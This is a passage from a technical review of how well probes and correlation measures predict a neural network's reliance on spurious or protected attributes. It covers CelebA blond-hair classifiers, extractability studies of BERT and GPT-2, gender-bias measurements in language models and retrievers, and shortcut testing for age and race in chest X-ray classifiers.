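with the attribute: 0.8 × (1, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 0) = (0.8, 0)

without it: 0.2 × (1, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 0) = (0.2, 0)

The line joining the groups and the line joining the classes both run along the first axis. The cosine is therefore 1 and the index is at its maximum, even though the embedding contains no information about the attribute beyond what can be inferred from the class. Shares of 51% and 49% would give the same result, because the index doesn't depend on how far apart the groups are.

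Adding real information about the attribute can even lower the index. If the two groups are equally large and the attribute also shifts people by 1 along the second axis, the direction between the class means becomes (1, 0.6) and the direction between the group means becomes (0.6, 1). The index falls to 0.78. This helps explain why, when Deng and colleagues trained with their BFR penalty, the index could rise towards 1 as the difference between men and women within each class shrank.

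The table gives their results for the blond-hair task with ResNet-50 networks, which are larger than the ones they probed for twelve attributes. The BFR penalty is meant to shrink within-class separation.

| Training method | IBMI | Within-class separation | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.559 | 0.018 | 49.1% |
| LfF | 0.881 | 0.082 | 55.9% |
| JTT | 0.647 | 0.008 | 80.2% |
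| DFR | 0.559 | 0.018 | 81.3% |
| DebiAN | 0.896 | 0.060 | 62.6% |
| GroupDRO | 0.650 | 0.019 | 88.0% |

LfF and DebiAN both had better worst-group accuracy than ordinary training, despite a much higher index. Across the six methods, the rank correlation between the index and worst-group accuracy is about −0.03 (computed here). An auditor who used the index to measure reliance would have ranked the ordinary network among the least reliant.

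The class mix may not fully explain the high values for LfF and DebiAN, since their within-class separation was higher too. But within-class separation depends on the scale of the embeddings. Doubling every number in them quadruples the separation, even if halving the head's weights keeps the predictions the same. Neither measure includes the head, which is the only part that DFR retrains.

The same confound weakens the ultrasound test. A scanner probe trained on the skewed images can score well by recognising the view, and its weights would then align with the view weights even if the network did not use the scanner. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* acknowledges that a high cosine cannot show whether the network uses the scanner to predict the view or the view just reveals the scanner. Singh's balanced probe sets should reduce this problem.

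### Scale and correlated coordinates

The angle also depends on how the network scales the coordinates of its embedding. Multiplying the second coordinate of the invented embedding by 10 and dividing head B's second weight by 10 changes the head's weights from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.6, 0.08) and lowers its cosine with the gender probe from 0.8 to 0.13. Yet every prediction stays the same, and changing a person's gender still moves the output by 1.6.

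Cain (2026) points out in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* that this works for any reversible linear change of coordinates. Cain applied such changes to two small image classifiers and adjusted their heads to compensate. The predictions stayed the same, but the cosines between pairs of embeddings changed by an average of 0.13 in one network and 0.05 in the other.

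Scale also affects the probe's training, for the same reason that the classifier in Holstege and colleagues' simulation favoured the larger coordinate. To change the output by v when the embedding moves one standard deviation along a direction with variance λ, a probe needs a weight of v/√λ along that direction, which adds v²/λ to a penalty on squared weights. The penalty therefore favours high-variance directions, and two probes trained with it may have similar weights even if their attributes are only weakly related.

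Correlated coordinates cause a different error. Suppose the first coordinate is the attribute plus some unrelated variation, and the second is that variation alone. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, so its weights are proportional to (1, −1), but changing the attribute by one unit moves the embedding by (1, 0).

| Head's weights | Change in output when the attribute changes | Cosine with the probe's weights | Cosine with the attribute's shift |
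|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.71 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | −0.71 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |

The second head's output doesn't depend on the attribute, yet its weights have a high absolute cosine with the probe's. The third head's cosine with the probe is zero, even though its output does depend on the attribute. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) gives the general reason: a linear model's weights have to cancel distracting variation as well as pick up the signal, so they usually don't point in the signal's direction.

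In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) found an attribute's true direction in image networks by comparing pictures with and without an added feature, such as a timestamp. The difference between the two groups' average activations matched that direction better than a linear classifier's weights did, at every convolutional layer they tested in one network and on all three datasets. The classifier's weights separated the groups better, so high probe accuracy doesn't guarantee a good estimate of the attribute's direction.

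An auditor can remove both problems by whitening the embeddings before fitting and comparing the classifiers. Standardising would give each coordinate the same variance but leave the correlations between coordinates. Holstege and colleagues compared whitening with standardising when training new heads on real networks' embeddings. On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points over no preprocessing and 23.6 over standardising. It also helped on CelebA, but made no significant difference on MultiNLI, the sentence-pair data that Singh used. Whitening can inflate noise when there are few examples per coordinate, so they used a corrected estimate of the variances. An auditor with 2,048 coordinates and a few thousand balanced pictures should do the same.

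Whitening doesn't remove the confound from the class mix. In whitened coordinates, the cosine between two sets of weights equals the correlation between the two classifiers' outputs. If hair colour and gender match for 95% of people, head A's output and the gender probe's output have a correlation of 0.9, even though head A doesn't use gender. The auditor has to calculate the whitening on people balanced across the four groups, where that correlation is zero.

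### Measuring the shift in the head's output

An alternative is to use the size of the attribute's shift as well as its direction. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, derive a formula in which worst-group error depends on both. For a single set of weights, the attribute's part is

S = (w · Δ) / √(wᵀΣw)

where Δ is the average difference between attribute groups within the same class and Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings. The numerator is the average difference in the head's output between, say, men and women with the same hair colour. The denominator is the standard deviation of that output. Rescaling or mixing the coordinates leaves S unchanged, provided the head compensates, and comparing people within a class avoids the confound in IBMI.

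In the example where hair colour matches gender for 95% of people, S is 0 for head A and about 1.17 for head B. For head B, the corresponding figure for hair colour, with gender held fixed, is about 0.88. Under the formula, error in the worst group exceeds 50% when the attribute's part is larger than the label's, which is consistent with head B misclassifying every blond man.

Because the head is linear, moving an embedding by Δ would change its output by exactly w · Δ, but it is uncertain what Δ represents. In CelebA, Δ includes features that correlate with gender, so a network that responded only to lipstick could have a large S for gender. An average can also hide reliance, as in the demographic-parity example, where the overall difference between men's and women's scores was zero.

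Direction-based scores have also performed poorly in a test with a known shortcut. One such score, TCAV, is the share of examples for which a small step along a feature's direction raises the output for a class. *Hide and Seek* (2026) trained classifiers on pictures in which between 0% and 100% of each class had a coloured block that identified the class. As the block became more common, the classifiers relied less on the pictures' real features, and a score for those features should have tracked that change. TCAV's correlation with the shift in reliance was 0.27 on CelebA and −0.42 on COCO pictures, neither significant. With only eleven shortcut rates, a correlation had to be about 0.6 to be significant, so the test could have missed a moderate relationship.

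## When the two numbers predict what a model will learn to use

The previous sections measured networks after training, when the head may or may not use what the embedding encodes. Probing and correlation work better for predicting what a model will learn to use. Before fine-tuning (the further training that adapts a pretrained model to a task), an auditor can compare how easily the model extracts an attribute with how easily it extracts the feature it ought to use. Together with the correlation, this comparison predicts fairly well which of the two the model will learn to rely on.

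### Comparing a shortcut with its competitor

*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) begins with the puzzle of why BERT, when developers fine-tune it on sentence pairs, relies on word overlap even though it has access to a better feature. In the training data, word overlap gave the right answer for 90% of the pairs that had it. But probes can recover the better feature, who did what to whom, from BERT's embeddings more than 90% of the time.

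Their experiments reduce the problem to two yes-or-no features. The target feature, t, always determines the label. The spurious feature, s, usually accompanies t in training but does not determine the label. An example can have both features, neither, only s or only t. The training data contain no t-only examples, so the only evidence against relying on s comes from s-only examples, which a model that relies on s will misclassify.

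The share of s-only examples, p, is another way of stating the correlation. If the remaining examples are split equally between "both" and "neither", as they were here, the formula for phi reduces to

φ = (1 − p) / (1 + p)

A counterexample rate of 0.1% gives a phi of 0.998, 1% gives 0.98, 10% gives 0.82 and 50% gives 0.33. The first two correlations are almost the same, although the second dataset has ten times as many counterexamples.

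The second number is relative extractability:

MDL(s) / MDL(t)

where MDL is the code length described earlier. A ratio above 1 means that the target is easier to extract than the spurious feature. To measure MDL(s), Lovering and colleagues trained a classifier to tell s-only examples from those with neither feature, which holds the label fixed. For MDL(t), they used s-only examples and those with both features, which holds the spurious feature fixed. Neither classifier could therefore succeed by detecting the other feature.

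Training these classifiers could adjust the whole pretrained model, so they were not probes in the usual sense. The code length therefore reflects how quickly the model can learn to detect a feature, which is closer to what happens in fine-tuning.

### How much contrary evidence a model needs

Lovering and colleagues first trained a small network on sequences of ten numbers, where the spurious feature was the presence of the number 2. When the target feature was the presence of the number 1, the two features were about equally easy to extract, at 0.3 to 0.4 kilobits each, and the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training examples were s-only. When the target feature was that the first and last numbers matched, it took 398 kilobits to encode, and the network kept relying on the spurious feature when a large share of the examples contradicted it. The 398 figure is rough, since sending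 the 200,000 labels directly would take only 200 kilobits. It is this high because the classifiers overfitted the small early blocks.

They then built 20 datasets of English sentences from templates and fine-tuned language models to judge whether each sentence was grammatical. The targets were three grammar rules, including subject-verb agreement. The spurious features included sentence length, tense, and particular words. In one dataset, the noun just before the verb was singular in every grammatical sentence, as in "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman". In an s-only example, the verb was instead "wounds", which agrees with "lawyer" but not with "teachers".

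Each dataset started with 2,000 examples, and the s-only rate ranged from 0% to 50%. For each model and dataset, Lovering and colleagues recorded the lowest rate at which the F1 score exceeded 0.99. The table gives the rank correlation between that rate and three measures of extractability. A negative correlation for the ratio means that models needed less evidence when the target was relatively easy to extract.

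| Model | MDL(s)/MDL(t) | MDL(s) alone | MDL(t) alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.71 | 0.44 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.73 | 0.14 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.27 | 0.48 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.45 | −0.08 |
| LSTM with GloVe word vectors | −0.58 | −0.49 | 0.36 |

The ratio predicted the outcome better than either feature's code length alone, though for RoBERTa it barely improved on the spurious feature's. The choice of datasets may explain why the spurious feature's code length predicted so well. For BERT, the target features' code lengths ranged from 93 to 443 bits, while the spurious features' ranged from 12 to 3,421, so most of the variation in the ratio came from the spurious feature. An auditor who measures only a sensitive attribute's extractability can't assume that competing features will vary so little in how hard they are to extract.

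When the target was much easier to extract than the spurious feature, models learned the target even without any s-only examples. In that case, the spurious feature was perfectly correlated with the label and the models could have learned to detect it, but their decisions did not appear to depend on it, so a forecast based on the correlation alone would have been wrong.

The strength of the relationship depends on how researchers measure it. When the measure used validation loss instead of code length, the correlation was between −0.56 and −0.81 for the four pretrained transformers and almost zero for the LSTM. The LSTM is a poor test because it could learn the target by itself in only 11 of the 20 datasets. Lovering and colleagues also correlate the ratio with the average F1 score across s-only rates. This correlation is 0.79 for BERT, 0.57 for T5 and 0.73 for GPT-2, and it is positive because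 a higher F1 score is better.

They also say they have not established that extractability causes use. Something else, such as a single word that reveals the feature, might make it both easy to extract and likely to be used. They suggest testing this by first training a model on another task that makes a feature easier to extract.

### The same measurement for blond hair

To apply this to the blond-hair task, an auditor would start with the pretrained backbone. The rule that fails in this task is "men are not blond", so "man" is the spurious feature and "not blond" is the target. The s-only pictures are the 1,387 blond men, or 0.85% of the training set. The auditor would measure MDL(s) as the code length for telling men from women within one hair-colour class, and MDL(t) as the code length for telling blond from non-blond people within one gender.

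CelebA does not exactly match Lovering and colleagues' design because it also has 71,629 t-only pictures, the non-blond women. The network can learn from them that non-blond people are not always men, so a threshold from the language experiments would not apply directly.

Inconsistent target labels also affect the ratio, because they raise MDL(t) and make the spurious feature look relatively easier. In *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing*, Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky (2020) examined CelebA's labels by eye. They judged the labels for blond hair reasonably consistent but often disagreed with those for straight hair and pale skin. The labels for "young" and "attractive" seemed to depend on the person's perceived gender, so a model may have to use gender to predict them accurately.

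### Training by reward

Developers often follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates text and receives a score instead of a correct label. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) tested whether relative extractability still predicts what the model learns. GPT-2 continued the openings of film reviews, and a second model rewarded positive continuations when the opening had the target feature and negative ones when it did not.

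The models again needed more contrary evidence when the target was harder to extract. With the most extractable targets, they needed no s-only examples. In one task, the target was the word "film" instead of "movie" and the spurious feature was the word "a" at the start. The ratio was 0.65, and an s-only rate of 1% was enough for high reward on s-only prompts. When the target was a high rating out of ten and the spurious feature was the word "review", the ratio was 0.57 and the model needed 5%. When the target was an even number of spaces, which is very hard to detect, the ratio was 0.19 and the model needed 50%.

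Success on s-only prompts did not always mean that the model had learned the target. In most tasks, more s-only examples did not reliably improve rewards on prompts with only the target feature. In the task with spaces, high s-only rates also caused a sharp drop in reward on prompts with both features. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to write negative text whatever the prompt, which would mean it had stopped using the spurious feature without learning to use the target.

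The study is small, with six tasks in its main experiment. Cruz and colleagues also left out runs that failed to earn high rewards on prompts with neither feature, so the results describe only training that went reasonably well. They argue that developers would normally discard such runs too.

### Ease of learning in image networks

Comparing competing features also predicts reliance in image networks. In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-18 on stacked pairs of pictures, like those Kirichenko and colleagues used. In training, both halves always matched the label. They treated the bottom half as the core feature and the top half as the spurious one, then tested the network with the top half blanked out.

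They measured a feature's difficulty by prediction depth, the number of layers a network needs before its prediction settles. To find it, they applied a nearest-neighbour classifier to each layer's embeddings and noted the layer after which the classifier's prediction stopped changing. A lower prediction depth means an easier feature.

| Core feature (depth) | Spurious feature (depth) | Accuracy with the spurious half blanked out |
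|---|---|---|
| Coat or dress (3.9) | Aeroplane or car (6.8) | 98.95% |
| Coat or dress (3.9) | 0 or 1 (2.2) | 50.75% |
| Two Japanese characters (5.0) | Aeroplane or car (6.8) | 98.30% |
| Two Japanese characters (5.0) | 0 or 1 (2.2) | 50.48% |
| 0 or 1 (2.2) | Aeroplane or car (6.8) | 99.5% |
| 0 or 1 (2.2) | White patch on one of two characters (1.1) | 68.78% |

The correlation between the spurious feature and the label is 1 in every row. The network hardly relied on the spurious feature when it was harder than the core feature. When the spurious feature was easier, accuracy without it fell to chance in two cases and to 69% in the third, where results varied widely between runs.

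Murali and colleagues add that how hard a feature is to learn depends on the network. They describe a task in which the position of a white patch reveals whether a digit is odd or even. A network that ignores the position of image patches can't use this cue, but a fully connected network learns it easily. An extractability score for one architecture may therefore be a poor predictor for another.

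### Predictivity and availability

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) varied both numbers independently. Predictivity is how often a feature indicates the correct training label, so it plays the role of the correlation. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. In their artificial data, a core feature indicated the correct label 90% of the time. A shortcut feature was never more predictive than the core feature and was often less predictive, but they made it more available by multiplying its signal.

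They then compared each network's reliance on the shortcut with that of the statistically best classifier for the same data, because some use of a predictive shortcut can be sensible. When the two features were equally predictive, the networks over-relied on the more available one. With enough amplification, the networks favoured the shortcut even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks showed more of this bias.

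For a wide network with one hidden layer of units that compute max(0, x), Hermann and colleagues also derived a rule. If the shortcut is the more available feature, the bias favours it when

a(s) × μ(s) > a(c) × μ(c)

where a is a feature's amplification and μ is the distance from its average in either class to the midpoint between the classes, in standard deviations. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of about 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of about 1.04. By this rule, the weaker shortcut would need a signal about 1.24 times as strong as the core feature's.

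The derivation uses several approximations, so the threshold is only a guide. The same theory predicts no such bias in linear networks, but linear models can still be biased in some settings. The linear classifiers that Holstege and colleagues trained relied heavily on a spurious coordinate because it was larger.

Hermann and colleagues then trained ResNet-18 networks on Waterbirds. As the background became more predictive in training, accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell much more than the best classifier's would have. They found the same pattern in a similar test on CelebA, with "attractive" as the label and smiling as the other feature. They concluded that the background and the smile were more available than the features the networks should have used.

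This conclusion does not help forecast reliance, because it infers availability from the over-reliance that availability is supposed to predict. Their next experiment is stronger because it changed availability directly and measured the effect on reliance, which Lovering and colleagues had not done. They made the Waterbirds backgrounds less available by enlarging the birds, deleting patches of the background or removing its colour. Accuracy on mismatched pictures rose, showing that the models relied less on the background.

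Older experiments link availability to probing. When several features predicted the label equally well, networks tended to represent the one that a linear probe could most easily decode before training, according to *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024). Probing an untrained network is therefore another way to forecast which feature will dominate.

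### How the amount of data changes the forecast

Neither extractability nor correlation takes account of how many examples the network will see. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, published in March, propose a way to include this. They treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The description first specifies a rule and then corrects for what the rule leaves uncertain about each of N labels:

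total bits = L + N × h

where L is the cost of the rule and h is the average number of bits needed per label once the rule is known. A simple shortcut has a low L but a higher h than an accurate, complicated rule. The accurate rule gives the shorter description once N exceeds

N* = (L(accurate) − L(shortcut)) / (h(shortcut) − h(accurate))

In an invented example, a balanced attribute agrees with the label 95% of the time, so phi is 0.9. Predicting the label from the attribute then leaves about 0.29 bits of uncertainty per example. If the accurate rule makes no errors but takes 4,000 more bits to learn, the switch comes at about 14,000 examples. With 75% agreement, phi is 0.5, the uncertainty is 0.81 bits, and the switch comes at about 4,900 examples. A stronger correlation delays the switch, and so does a larger difference in how hard the two rules are to learn.

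Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits, which networks had to classify as smaller or larger than five. The colour of a digit was an easy but less reliable cue. To estimate L for each feature, they trained networks on data in which only that feature was informative and added up the extra bits the networks needed before they learned it. This method is closely related to the online code for probes. They then trained networks on the full data and shuffled one feature at a time in the test pictures to see which feature the predictions depended on.

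The networks relied on colour when trained on few examples and on the digit's shape when trained on more. Across all versions of the task, the dataset size at which they switched had a correlation of 0.976 with the size the theory predicted.

Some of those versions included a third cue, a watermark at the edge of the picture. It predicted the label better than the digit's shape did, but a network had to memorise many patterns to use it. With enough data, networks switched from the shape to the watermark. More data can thus increase reliance on a spurious feature, and an attribute that is hard to extract may become useful to a model trained on a larger dataset.

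These results come from a single, partly artificial task with three separate cues. The theory also assumes that a network uses one feature at a time, while the real networks shifted gradually between features. Marty and colleagues expect practical tasks to involve several partly predictive features that interact, where the idea of a single dominant feature may not apply.

### Encoding and errors after training

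Another way to compare two trained networks is to measure how strongly their embeddings depend on the label and on the attribute. *Correct-N-Contrast* (Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues, 2022) does this with coloured digits, varying how closely the colours match the classes. It estimates the mutual information between the embedding and each property, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. As the match became closer, the embeddings carried more information about colour and less about the digit, and worst-group accuracy fell. It fell especially sharply once the embeddings carried more information about colour than about the digit.

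They also measured alignment loss, the average distance between the embeddings of examples with the same label but different attributes. They proved that, for each class and with high probability,

worst-group loss − average loss ≤ B × C × alignment loss + sampling error

where B limits the size of the head's weights and C limits how quickly the loss can change with the head's output. If the embeddings of blond men and blond women are close together, a head with small weights can't treat them very differently. The converse does not follow, because a large distance may lie in a direction that the head ignores.

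The measures tracked accuracy less closely on CelebA. Two variants of Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues' training method reached worst-group accuracies of 79.2% and 75.0%. The less accurate variant had the lower alignment loss and contained less information about gender, although its accuracy varied by almost six points between runs. Deng and colleagues' comparison is harder to reconcile with a close link, since JTT nearly doubled worst-group accuracy without lowering the gender probe's score. In the digit experiment, changing the correlation changed both encoding and accuracy, so the experiment can't show that encoding alone would predict accuracy when the correlation is fixed.

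### Gender extractability and biased decisions

Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, compared gender extractability with several measures of bias. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa for two tasks, using either the original data or data altered to reduce bias. One task was to predict people's occupations from their biographies. The other was coreference resolution, working out which words refer to the same person (for example, whether "she" refers to the physician or the secretary).

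For coreference, extractability explained between 78% and 84% of the variation in seven of the ten bias measures across the fine-tuned models. For the other three, which compare errors with the share of women in each occupation, it explained at most 22%. One of the seven was the difference in F1 score between sentences that fit occupational stereotypes and sentences that go against them. When Orgad and colleagues added copies of the training examples with male entities replaced by female ones, this difference fell from 6.6 to 2.3 points, and the compression of gender fell from 1.98 to 1.50.

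The results for occupations were much weaker. Bias in the table is a correlation across occupations. It is high when the model recognises women more reliably than men in occupations where women are common, and less reliably than men where women are rare. For the last column, Orgad and colleagues froze the backbone and trained a new head on the original, unbalanced data.

| Training data for the backbone | Compression of gender | Bias, original head | Bias, new head |
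|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Rarer gender in each occupation oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Commoner gender in each occupation subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Names and gendered words removed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Subsampling more than halved the bias while hardly changing the compression of gender, but retraining the head brought most of the bias back. Removing names and gendered words made gender much harder to extract but barely reduced this measure of bias. Extractability explained 5% of the variation in the measure with the original heads and 30% with the retrained ones. Retraining increased the share it explained for eight of the nine bias measures.

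The occupation results therefore support a narrower claim than the coreference results. Gender extractability helped to predict how much bias a new head would acquire from biased data, as it did for Deng and colleagues' blond-hair networks, but it was of little use for judging the current model. For both tasks, the many data points came from only four versions of the training data, repeated with different random seeds, so the evidence for a general relationship is weaker than it appears from the number of models.

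The choice of attribute may explain part of the difference between the tasks. In the biographies, the probe predicted the gender of the person described. In the coreference task, it predicted an occupation's stereotypical gender from the word for the occupation, with the pronouns hidden. A model that encodes this stereotype already encodes the association that would lead it to link "she" to the secretary. A model that encodes a person's gender must still connect it with an occupation before it can make a biased decision.

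### A gap that remained without gender

*MultiContrievers* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) studies retrievers, which search a collection for documents that answer a query. A retriever computes an embedding for the query and for each document, then ranks the documents by the dot product of their embeddings with the query's. The researchers trained 25 retrievers from different copies of BERT and analysed the performance of 24, leaving out one that behaved very unusually.

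Gender was highly extractable. Its compression was 9% to 47% higher in the retrievers than in the BERT models they started from. Compression of occupation also rose, and the ratio of gender compression to occupation compression fell. By the reasoning of Lovering and colleagues, the lower ratio should make the retrievers slightly less likely to use gender as a shortcut for occupation.

To test whether the retrievers used gender, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues selected queries about entities and labelled them male, female or neutral. For example, "who is the first foreign born first lady?" requires gender. Retrievers with more extractable gender did better on the gendered queries but not on the neutral ones. The researchers then removed gender from the embeddings with a linear projection, which reduced its compression to 1.4, where 1 means that a probe gains nothing. Scores fell by about 5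 points on gendered queries and did not change on neutral ones, so the retrievers had used gender appropriately.

The retrievers also performed differently on queries about women and queries about men. Removing gender lowered performance equally on both, so the gap stayed the same. If the retrievers' use of gender had caused the gap, it should have narrowed. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues conclude that the bias came from the documents, the queries or both. For example, articles about women might be less informative, or the questions about them might be harder.

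Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues repeated Orgad and colleagues' study with their own removal method and report equivalent results, so the removal method does not explain why their retriever results differ from that study's. The more basic difference is in the training tasks. An occupation classifier learns from labels that correlate with gender, so it can lower its training error by using gender in place of evidence about someone's work. The retrievers learned to match passages from the same document. They had no occupation label to predict, and gender was often one of the criteria in a query. Extractability and correlation can predict that a model will learn a shortcut only when the shortcut lowers its training error.

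The two studies also measured different kinds of bias. In the biographies, the model could make different decisions about men and women because it had learned to associate gender with occupation. In the retrieval test, a system that treated every embedding alike could still score worse on queries about women if the collection's documents about women were poorer. The main remaining doubt is that the retrievers may have kept some gender information in another form, because the projection removed only linearly readable information.

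## Changing how strongly a medical model encodes age or race

Orgad and colleagues could compare only the models produced by their four versions of the training data. A stronger test is to deliberately vary how strongly a model encodes an attribute and check whether its errors change too. Researchers in medical imaging developed such a test after learning that networks can predict a patient's race from an X-ray.

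### Why readable race caused alarm

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reported that chest X-ray classifiers consistently underdiagnosed under-served groups, more often labelling sick patients in those groups as healthy. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On chest X-rays, the AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.99, even when the images came from other hospitals. Radiologists had generally assumed that nobody could identify race from medical images.

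Gichoya and colleagues could not identify the cue that networks used to predict race. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of only 0.55, and the diagnoses alone reached at most 0.61. Networks still predicted race well from images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not recognize them as X-rays. Results may differ for other kinds of scan. For ultrasound videos of the heart, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) found that race was harder to predict, and that the predictions seemed to come from known confounders.

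Gichoya and colleagues showed that networks can detect race, and concluded that AI models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different health outcomes for different racial groups. Their evidence for this conclusion was indirect, because other studies had shown that diagnostic networks perform unequally, but they had not connected that unequal performance to the networks' ability to detect race. They acknowledge that their work established no new disparities.

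### The same probe on networks that never learned race

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) replied in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that a successful race probe does not show that the model uses race. They trained race probes on four frozen backbones, including one trained only on images from White patients and one trained only on everyday photographs. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing each racial group from the other two on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays.

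| Backbone | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to detect disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained to detect disease, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

A network trained only on White patients could not have learned that race correlates with disease. Yet the probe predicted race from its embeddings about as well as from those of the disease network trained on all patients. The probe's score on this second network is therefore no evidence that the network had learned to use race.

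Glocker and colleagues then tested in other ways whether the network used race. They chose a cut-off at which 20% of sick patients overall would wrongly be labelled "no finding". Among Black patients, the rate was 23% in CheXpert and 25% in MIMIC-CXR, another public collection. The rates fell to 20% and 21% when they resampled the test images so that the racial groups matched in size, age and disease rates, so much of the apparent bias had come from the make-up of the test data. But a gap remained for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. On the resampled CheXpert images, the network detected 72% of cases among Black patients, 78% among White patients and 80% among Asian patients.

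Glocker and colleagues also examined the directions along which the embeddings varied most. The direction that best separated sick from healthy patients showed an obvious pattern for age but not for race or sex. However, the network's output for pleural effusion was distributed differently for Black patients. The researchers found no strong evidence that the network used race, but warned that their methods could miss weak relationships.

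### How shortcut testing works

In *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) proposed changing how strongly a model encodes an attribute. They worked mainly with age, using a public chest X-ray collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The procedure has five steps.

1. Add a second head to the diagnostic network, so that one head predicts the disease and the other predicts age from the same backbone.
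2. Train the whole network, multiplying the age head's gradient by a chosen number before it reaches the backbone. The gradient determines how training adjusts the weights to reduce an error. A positive number makes the backbone encode age more strongly, a negative number makes it hide age, and zero gives the ordinary diagnostic network.
3. Repeat this for 25 numbers between −0.1 and +0.1, with five random seeds each, to get 125 networks.
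4. For each network, measure how strongly it encodes age and how unfair its diagnoses are.
5. Calculate the rank correlation between the two across the networks.

If the network is unfair because it uses age, changing how strongly it encodes age should change how unfair it is. If it encodes age only incidentally, changing the encoding should have no consistent effect on unfairness.

Brown and colleagues measured how strongly a network encodes age by the average error, in years, of a linear probe that predicts age. Guessing the average age for everyone gives an error of 13.6 years, which serves as the base rate, and training a whole network to predict age gives an error of 6.4 years. The ordinary pleural effusion network had an error of 11.9 years, about a quarter of the way from the base rate to the fully trained network. The correlation will be unreliable unless the 125 networks cover most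 of the range from 13.6 to 6.4 years.

The measure of unfairness is called separation. Brown and colleagues fitted two logistic regressions that predict from a patient's age whether the network gives a positive diagnosis, one for patients who have the disease and one for patients who don't. Then

separation = (|β₁| + |β₀|) / 2

where β₁ and β₀ are the age coefficients in the two regressions. Separation is zero if neither the detection rate nor the false-alarm rate rises or falls steadily with age. A value of 0.01 corresponds to a factor of e^(0.01 × 10), or 1.105, over ten years. Brown and colleagues describe this as a 10.5% change in performance per decade, but strictly it is a change in the odds. A network that detects 80% of cases at one age would detect about 81.6% among patients ten years older.

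### Results for chest X-rays

In the original data, patients with pleural effusion were only slightly older than those without it. Brown and colleagues also made a biased training set by dropping some older patients without effusion and some younger patients with it. They made a balanced set too, in which the two groups had matching ages.

| Training data | Mean age with effusion | Mean age without | Separation, ordinary network | Correlation of age error with separation |
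|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.3 | 48.2 | 0.011 | −0.224 |
| Biased | 55.8 | 44.6 | 0.040 | −0.668 |
| Balanced | 50.1 | 50.0 | 0.002 | 0.116 (not significant) |

A larger age error means weaker encoding, so a negative correlation means the networks that encoded age more weakly were fairer. By this test, the original data produced a weak shortcut and the biased data a strong one. With the biased data, hiding age roughly halved the unfairness and made the diagnoses only slightly less accurate.

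Measuring encoding alone could not have revealed this. Among networks with an age error between 8.5 and 9.5 years, average separation was 0.0016 for those trained on the balanced data and 0.0384 for those trained on the biased data, a 24-fold difference. This is evidence against using the probe alone but not against the full check, because the correlation between age and effusion also differed between the two datasets. An auditor with both measurements would have been right to suspect the networks trained on the biased data.

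Two other diagnoses, atelectasis (a partial collapse of the lung) and "abnormal" (any finding), are harder to explain with the full check. These are the results for the original data.

| Diagnosis | Difference in mean age | Age error, ordinary network | Separation, ordinary network | Effect of weaker age encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 3.1 years | 11.9 years | 0.011 | Fairer |
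| Atelectasis | 3.8 years | 11.3 years | 0.016 | No dependence |
| Abnormal | 2.5 years | 11.4 years | 0.010 | Less fair |

Atelectasis had the largest age difference, the strongest encoding and the greatest unfairness, but its unfairness did not depend on the encoding. For "abnormal", networks that encoded age better were fairer, perhaps because the ordinary network used age too little. The age differences for all three labels were small, so an auditor might have dismissed them and missed the shortcut for effusion.

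The test also gave a clear result for race. Brown and colleagues trained networks on CheXpert to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, which 19.8% of the Black patients and 11.5% of the White patients had. The phi coefficient between race and cardiomegaly is only about 0.07 (computed here from the published counts), partly because fewer than one in ten of these patients were Black. Even so, unfairness correlated with how well a probe could predict race (0.469). The correlation is positive because a higher AUROC means stronger encoding. Some of the networks were fairer than the ordinary one and just as accurate.

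### The acne classifier

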